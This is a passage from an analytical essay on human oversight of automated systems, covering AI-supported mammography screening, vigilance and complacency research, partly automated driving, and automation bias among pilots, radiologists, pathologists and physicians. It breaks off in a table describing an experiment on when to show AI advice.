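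Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the latest results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the figures for detection and workload:

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
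| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, before or around the time of the next screening. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI-supported rate must be no more than 20% above the standard one. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports the 12% without the confidence interval.

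The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within about two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, while others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Even so, the trial is good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing noticeably more cancers.

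Sorting changes what those radiologists see. They already read hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes of the German programme. A rough calculation shows what happens when software sorts them first. If every mammogram gets one reading and some get a second, a 44.2% fall in readings means that about 12% of mammograms were read twice. In a retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. For 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer that screening could find, this gives:

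| Group | Mammograms | Cancers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Top score | 1,200 | 52 | 1 in 23 |
| Lower scores | 8,800 | 8 | 1 in 1,100 |

A radiologist who reads 400 unsorted mammograms a week would see two or three cancers. If she read only those to which software had given lower scores, she would see one cancer about every three weeks, and nobody would read the mammograms after her. People struggle to stay attentive when there is so rarely anything to find. The few cancers in this group may also be harder to see, because the software has already rated these mammograms as unlikely to show cancer.

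Better software makes this more extreme. A newer version in the same study gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening. If it still sent 12% of mammograms to two readers, the other 8,800 of every 10,000 would include only about four cancers, or 1 in 2,200. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reading, although some of their cancers may not have been visible yet.

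The next question is whether a person should read the lower-scoring group at all. Suppose the radiologist would find 60% of the group's eight cancers and call back 1% of the healthy women for more tests. She would find about five cancers and call back about 88 women unnecessarily. By the arithmetic used earlier, and without counting her time, her reading is worthwhile if a missed cancer does at least 18 times as much harm as an unnecessary callback.

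One proposal from Norway would drop some of these readings. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only those the software rated as high-risk. This would cut human readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Each examination there normally gets two readings, so a 70% cut leaves an average of 0.6, and at least 40% of the examinations would have no human reader. The study used past records, so radiologists did not work under this arrangement.

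In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, by contrast, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists still saw the normal mix of cases and formed their own view of each one, but the AI did not reduce the number of initial readings.

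A programme that sorts its cases by score could send a random sample of the lower-scoring ones to a second reader to see what the first reader misses. The sample would have to be large because, with one cancer in 1,100 mammograms, a sample of 10,000 would contain about nine cancers.

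## Why attention lapses when a machine is usually right

A radiologist who reads only the mammograms that software has rated low-risk sees about one cancer every three weeks. Psychologists first studied this kind of work in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its airborne radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to measure this.

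### Watching for something rare

Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one equal step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report each jump. The task was easy, but accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A telephone message partway through brought performance back up for a while.

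People also miss rare things when they have just started searching. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. One reason is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

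Radiologists show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. They also had radiologists read the same set in a test session where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the test. Because the images were the same, harder cancers can't explain the difference, but the radiologists may have been more careful in the test because they knew they were being tested.

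None of these people were supervising a machine, and they had only one thing to look at. An overseer usually has other work too, and that matters a great deal.

### The complacency experiments

By 1976 NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents had a category for complacency, but nobody had yet produced complacency in a laboratory. Thackray and Touchstone tried in 1989 by giving people a simulated air traffic control task with software that pointed out possible collisions. They made the software fail twice in two hours, once early and once late. People with the software were slower than unaided people to respond to the first failure but not to the second, so any complacency didn't last.

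Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 people do three tasks at once. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred on a screen, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge moved away from its normal position. Usually the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

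For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels. The researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people commit early to a view of a device if it behaves the same way each time they use it. They predicted that the two halves would perform equally at first, and that the people whose software had constant reliability would then fall behind.

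*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a study of 40 participants, found that people caught 33% of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all 11 that followed.

In the 1992 study, the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, which left participants to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. Those who had worked with steady software improved, but still caught fewer faults than the others.

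People still monitored the gauges poorly after Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved them from the side of the screen to the centre, so the gauges' position did not explain the lapses. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), the software failed only once in half an hour, less often than in earlier experiments. Many participants missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

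De Waard and colleagues (1999) found much the same in a driving simulator. Twenty people rode in a car that drove itself in a line of traffic. At the end of the trip the automation failed to slow down properly. The drivers had to take over to avoid coming dangerously close to another car, but half didn't.

### Where the attention goes

When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor only the gauges, the participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So people could see the faults. In the full simulation they also had to handle the joystick and the fuel, which left less attention for a task that the software usually handled. This may also be why Thackray and Touchstone found so little, since their participants had no separate manual tasks.

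The instructions also encouraged people to pay less attention to the gauges. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues told participants that the software would watch the gauges, so they should concentrate on the other two tasks. The researchers also told them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. People asked to supervise software on top of an existing job get similar instructions.

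*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A possible reason, inferred from the simulation, is that participants saw the effects of neglecting the joystick but rarely those of neglecting the gauges. If a participant neglected the joystick, the target visibly drifted. If she neglected the gauges, usually nothing happened, because the software corrected the fault, and even a fault that she and the software both missed corrected itself after ten seconds. An hour of this would teach her to steer better and look at the gauges less. The same explanation would apply to a caseworker who hears about a late file the same afternoon and about a wrongly approved claim a year later, if ever.

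The evidence that people watch a machine less the more reliable it is is weak. In the 1992 experiment, people with software that missed 7 of 16 faults did no better at catching its failures than people whose software missed 2. Each of these groups had six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and detected failures about equally well on all three. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally between the displays throughout, although the least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable.

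Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust a whole set of displays equally. A designer who mixes weak and strong tools on one screen may therefore be wrong to hope that users will learn which is which. Participants also detected fewer failures when their workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least give people something to look at.

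Seventy per cent is also close to a well-known threshold. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid. This is an average over many tasks, so it is only a rough guide. It is also easy to misuse, because it concerns people's overall performance with the aid, not how many of the aid's errors they catch. People using a tool that is right 95% of the time, far above the threshold, may still miss most of its errors.

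### How often is often enough?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had not established how often people should check. Checking takes attention away from other work, so it may be best to check a reliable machine only rarely, and someone who does this will miss some failures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault.

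The gauges make a good test of this argument. Suppose a participant looks at them at regular intervals and always recognises a fault when she looks. A fault lasts ten seconds, so looking every ten seconds catches all of them and looking every 30 seconds catches a third. When the software misses two faults in ten minutes, the numbers are:

| Time between looks | Looks in ten minutes | Share caught | Failures caught, out of 2 |
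|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 12.2 seconds | 49 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% | 0.7 |

To raise her detection rate from 33% to 82%, she would have to look 29 more times, and she would catch about one more failure. Nobody can say whether 33% was too low without knowing how much worse a missed failure is than a few seconds of poor steering.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of failures per hour, and *h* the harm done by each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. Someone who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* per hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected harm per hour is *rhT*/2. The total is lowest when

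*T* = √(2*c* / *rh*).

Suppose a ship's officer needs one minute to compare two position instruments. The main one fails once in 1,000 hours, and an hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing 2,000 minutes of his time. He should then check every hour. If the instrument fails only once in 100,000 hours, he should check every ten hours, and he will notice a failure about five hours late on average. After an accident he would look complacent, even though he had checked as often as he should have.

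This doesn't excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty. Their GPS lost its satellite signal more than 30 hours before the ship ran aground, so checking every ten hours would have given them about three chances to notice. The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. A ship on the wrong course in open water may come to no harm for a day and then suddenly run aground, so an officer should check more often near land.

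Checking a machine every few minutes is nearly useless if its failures do all their harm within seconds. Its overseer has to watch all the time, which Mackworth's volunteers could not sustain.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimal checking pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task. They compared this pattern with earlier data and found that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But those people became more efficient over time, and the researchers argued that growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. In their model, the optimal pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. That can't be true in every case, because a machine that never fails needs no checks.

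Moray and Inagaki were right to demand a standard, but people who check rarely may not have worked out a sensible policy. In the experiment with three displays, people looked at all three equally, even though anyone trying to catch as many failures as possible had good reason to look more often at the display that was wrong 30% of the time.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised the more radical objection that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that investigators use in place of an explanation. They argued that such a label cannot be proved wrong. Investigators say that an operator missed a signal because he was complacent, and their evidence that he was complacent is that he missed the signal.

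This criticism of accident reports is often fair. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of incidents involving track workers since 2005, in which the most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", at 75% of cases. A manager can learn little about what to change from a label that fits three-quarters of the incidents. The investigators also found a problem that managers can act on: in more than half of the incidents they analysed, site conditions had changed from those in the safety plan.

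The experiments are less vulnerable to this objection. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues made predictions that could have been wrong about who would miss more failures and how the gap would open over time. The effect also disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, which no one could have predicted from a term that explained everything. But an investigator who uses the term should be able to say how often the person checked and how often they should have.

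### Partly automated driving

Millions of people now oversee a machine whose failures can kill within seconds. In a car with what engineers call level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared this with ordinary driving. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

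| Outcome with automation on | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (lower) | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas (more) | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone (more) | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

The result for looking away is the most solid. It held in simulators and on real roads, and it remained when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, which a driver might need to supervise the system. For the other two outcomes, but not for this one, they found signs that journals had left out studies with null results. The increase in other activities was large in the three simulator samples (0.76) but small and not statistically significant in the seven samples from real roads (0.11).

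More surprisingly, automation didn't reduce workload. Supervising a car may take as much effort as driving it, in which case an easier job doesn't explain why drivers look away. But drivers who also had a second task reported less workload with automation on, while their reaction times suggested slightly more. As Vasta and Biondi point out, slow reactions can also mean that someone has too little to do and has stopped paying attention, so the reaction times don't settle whether automation reduces workload.

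Experience with the system may make inattention worse. In one of the reviewed studies, experienced users did more things unrelated to driving with the automation on than when driving themselves, though drivers overall did not. In another, ten drivers used an automated car for four weeks and handled their phones more with the system on, but only in the second part of the study. These studies are small, but they fit the laboratory finding that practice doesn't cure complacency.

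Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis covers where drivers look and excludes studies that examined only takeovers, so it can't show how many more hazards drivers miss. US guidelines treat a single glance away from the road as distracting if it lasts more than two seconds, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 63 metres in two seconds. A driver who looks away in a few long glances is in much more danger than one who looks away for the same total time in short glances.

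On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

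The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with complacency among its operators. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and years later, in 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case supports Moray and Inagaki's worry about who gets the blame, although nobody could defend watching a phone as an optimal checking policy.

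Carmakers have since sold systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, usually with a camera that checks where they are looking. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, after two night-time crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. In January 2025 it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis. The agency was concerned about the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed in the dark. A driver also sees badly in those conditions and has very little time to act, so the automation and its overseer are likely to fail together.

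### What might keep people looking

The remedy best tested in the laboratory is to hand the task back to people for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a similar simulation for three half-hour sessions. In the first 40 minutes under automation, every group caught few of the automation's failures. The researchers then gave the gauges back for ten minutes to everyone in one group, and in a second group only to those who had been monitoring poorly. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

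The sessions ended about 40 minutes later, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last a working day. It is also unclear how much of it came from doing the task by hand, because the comparison groups had no break and Mackworth had restored his volunteers' attention with only a telephone message. A comparison with another ten-minute interruption would have separated the effect of manual work from the effect of a break.

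At least the switching seems to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues four times automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back, and they found no lasting loss of performance. With six people for each task, they could have detected only a large loss. Handing work back is also practical only if a person can still do it at a reasonable speed, as a driver can when taking the wheel for ten minutes. A clerk can't take over from software that screens 10,000 payments an hour.

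Making a good machine worse is a poor way to keep people attentive, even though they watch a changeable machine more closely. Software that alternated between catching 14 and 9 faults out of 16 missed 28% of them on average. If people caught 82% of those, the software and the people together would have missed about 5% of all faults. With software that steadily caught 14 of 16, and people who caught 33% of the rest, they would have missed about 8%. The worse software would therefore have given the better combined result. But steady software that caught more than 95% of faults would miss fewer than either combination, even if the person overseeing it caught nothing.

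People might learn the same lesson from failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students manage a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. They let some students experience wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that these could happen. Students who had experienced them later checked more of the available evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but they still didn't check all of it, and they weren't clearly less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Failures are worth including in training because they take little effort to add, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard.

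Cameras that monitor a driver's gaze deal with the most obvious problem, a driver who isn't looking at the road. A camera with a prompt alarm, or a manager who reviewed the footage, might well have saved Elaine Herzberg. But a camera only shows where a driver is looking, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour, and then met a stationary car or a large garbage bag in their lane that their own car would not avoid. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen it and expected the car to avoid it.

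## How a recommendation changes human judgement, and when to show it

The drivers who crashed on the test track saw the obstacle but relied on the car to avoid it. A recommendation can also lead people to defer to a machine, even when they can see evidence against it and are free to act on that evidence. Psychologists first measured this effect in aviation, where a computer might recommend that a pilot shut down an engine that the gauges showed was running normally.

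### An aid that was usually right

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) was the first study to directly compare people with and without such an aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

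*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students handled 100 events with or without an automated aid. The aid failed to flag six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unflagged events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

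Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors by its users and caused about six. It would do net harm if the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented, which they easily could be in a cockpit.

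The students followed the aid even though they estimated, on average, that it announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before a simulated flight, the researchers reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

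### Doctors and wrong advice

A doctor who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice might have been wrong anyway, so medical researchers prefer to record the doctor's judgement both before and after the advice. They call it a negative consultation when wrong advice changes a right judgement to a wrong one, and a positive consultation when right advice corrects a wrong judgement. Negative consultations are now a standard measure of the harm advice does, but not every experiment can count them.

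Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. What they presented as an AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

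| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where its software was correct would conclude that beginners could oversee it as well as experts. But the figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms unaided, so we can't tell how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions reversed.

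Language models raise the same problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. That group scored 73.3% and the other 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The training clearly didn't make these physicians immune to bad recommendations. The trial was small, and it had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

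*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, with and without advice. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images unaided, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the help of a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

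On average, the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth. The researchers then looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a sample to be fit for one common genetic test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert changed sides to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were corrections and 38 were negative consultations. Changing to the AI's side therefore did slightly more harm than good, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

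Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% and note that earlier medical studies found 6% to 11%. This rate is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Suppose that in 80 of the 560 cases (the 80 is invented), the experts were right at first and the AI was on the wrong side of the line. Wrong advice would then have reversed 38 of those 80 right judgements, or nearly half. Anyone comparing two systems needs this second rate, because the first will fall as the AI improves, even if people follow its errors just as readily.

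The experiment also had no group that repeated the task unaided. People vary a good deal when they estimate percentages by eye, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without the AI.

### Being pulled part of the way

Advice can also shift a judgement without replacing it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have been shown and usually don't adjust far enough from it. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). By these weights, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end at about 29%, which is less than halfway to the AI's estimate but above the 25% line.

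Under time pressure the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. In the 19 negative consultations with the countdown, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the 19 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, that gap could easily be chance. The change in weights is better evidence, because it draws on all the estimates and because a separate test of how far the experts moved towards the AI gave the same result.

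Giving advice a weight of nearly one half isn't a mistake in itself. If a person and a machine make independent errors of similar size, the average of their estimates is more accurate than either. More generally, if *s* is the typical size of the person's errors and *m* that of the machine's, the best weight for the machine is

*s*² / (*s*² + *m*²).

This gives the machine a weight of one half when it is as accurate as the human, and one fifth when its errors are twice as large as the human's. The pathologists gave less weight to the AI when it was inaccurate, but they still moved towards its recommendation.

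### Three reasons for following wrong advice

A wrong report doesn't show whether the radiologist failed to look at the scan or looked and deferred to the software. Deferring may have been reasonable, because the software may be right more often than she is on such scans.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated some of these cases. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on particular readings, and the computer logged every click. In the first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Seven had not checked everything they needed to, but the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid.

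That looks like deference. But students who spotted the error had spent longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones, and those who followed the aid had not. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

| What they had done | Students |
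|---|---|
| Had not checked everything needed | 6 |
| Had opened every reading needed but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Knew that the readings contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although they had just opened a reading that showed it was much too low. They were still going through the routine of checking but had stopped taking in what they saw, so someone reviewing only a log of their clicks would have judged them careful overseers.

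Skitka reached a similar conclusion by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and telling them how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and, on average, had no preference for the computer. So people may not discount the gauges at all when they know what both sources indicate. But these were choices on paper, and telling the students how reliable each source was removed much of the difficulty.

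In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) make a moral argument about two forms of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. They regard this as akin to negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They argue that people who do this give up the judgement they have a duty to exercise.

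The distinction is useful, but the four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in don't fit either category. They tried to check, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense, and they can't have deferred to the aid over evidence they hadn't taken in. The weak form also arguably deserves less criticism, because by the arithmetic of checking in the previous section, someone who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be checking at a sensible rate.

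A game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, is better evidence that the strong form exists. Players saw a partner's record and judged whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves. When they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44% did. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference.

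### When deferring is reasonable

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities warrant, however unsure of themselves people are. They are answering the objection that people who defer to a better judge are not biased. On that view, Rosbach's pathologists, whose reversals Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong automation bias, may simply have doubted their own estimates. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy and knows that the AI's training data contained few people with such irregular incomes, but still accepts its high-risk rating. His low confidence in himself doesn't justify ignoring what he knows about the AI.

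They are right about the loan officer, because he had a specific reason to distrust this particular rating. But a negative consultation doesn't show that the person had any such reason. Suppose that a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a machine in 90%, that each case has two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
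| Doctor first right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor first wrong | 180 | 20 |

They disagree in 260 cases, and the machine is right in 180 of them, or 69%. If the doctor can't tell which 180, her best policy is to side with the machine every time. She will then correct 180 of her own errors and change 80 right answers to wrong ones. A researcher would record negative consultations in 8% of cases, in the middle of the range found in medicine, even though she acted reasonably. A rate of negative consultations therefore doesn't prove bias unless it is compared with the rate of positive ones.

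But this doctor is useless as an overseer, because she always agrees with the machine and so the final answers are the same as they would be without her. To catch its errors, she needs evidence about when to trust her own judgement over the machine's, which accusing her of bias won't provide.

People may also follow advice they think is wrong because overriding it is risky for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence, and changing how the recommendations are displayed will not remove that risk.

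### Why more distrust is not the cure

In the table above, a doctor who always ignored the machine's advice would avoid 80 reversals but leave 180 errors of her own uncorrected. Under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, did more harm there than over-reliance.

People also often give recommendations too little weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, so access to the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that the typical person moves only about 30% of the way towards advice from other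 people.

The case is less clear with chatbots. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%. The chatbot on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice. But the researchers wrote a careful prompt when they tested the chatbot alone, and physicians who asked it poor questions may never have received good advice.

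Training that makes people distrust a machine could therefore do as much harm as good, so it is safer to train them to check its output. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half the students one wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust took about 20 right diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost everything, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% for the others. When the aid failed at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The extra checking takes some time but doesn't lead anyone to reject a right diagnosis.

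General warnings do less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the flight simulator alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify all the aid's output. For half, the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did working in pairs. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not affect how many events they missed when the aid was silent.

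Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault that training could correct, when there are several mechanisms and training doesn't deal with all of them. Their objection also applies to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. The review uses "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so its general findings can't show which remedy suits which cause. Its main recommendation is still sensible. It concludes that explanations often fail to make decisions more accurate, and that designers should concentrate on getting people to verify the output for themselves.

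### Judging first and seeing the advice afterwards

One way to get people to look at the evidence is to hold back the recommendation until they have done so. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people recruited online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested answers. The experiment had six conditions:

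| Condition | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The picture only |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with its reasons |
| Uncertainty | The suggestion at once, with a sign of how sure the AI was |
| Update | The suggestion only after they had made their own choice, which they could then change |
| On demand | The suggestion only if they clicked to see it |
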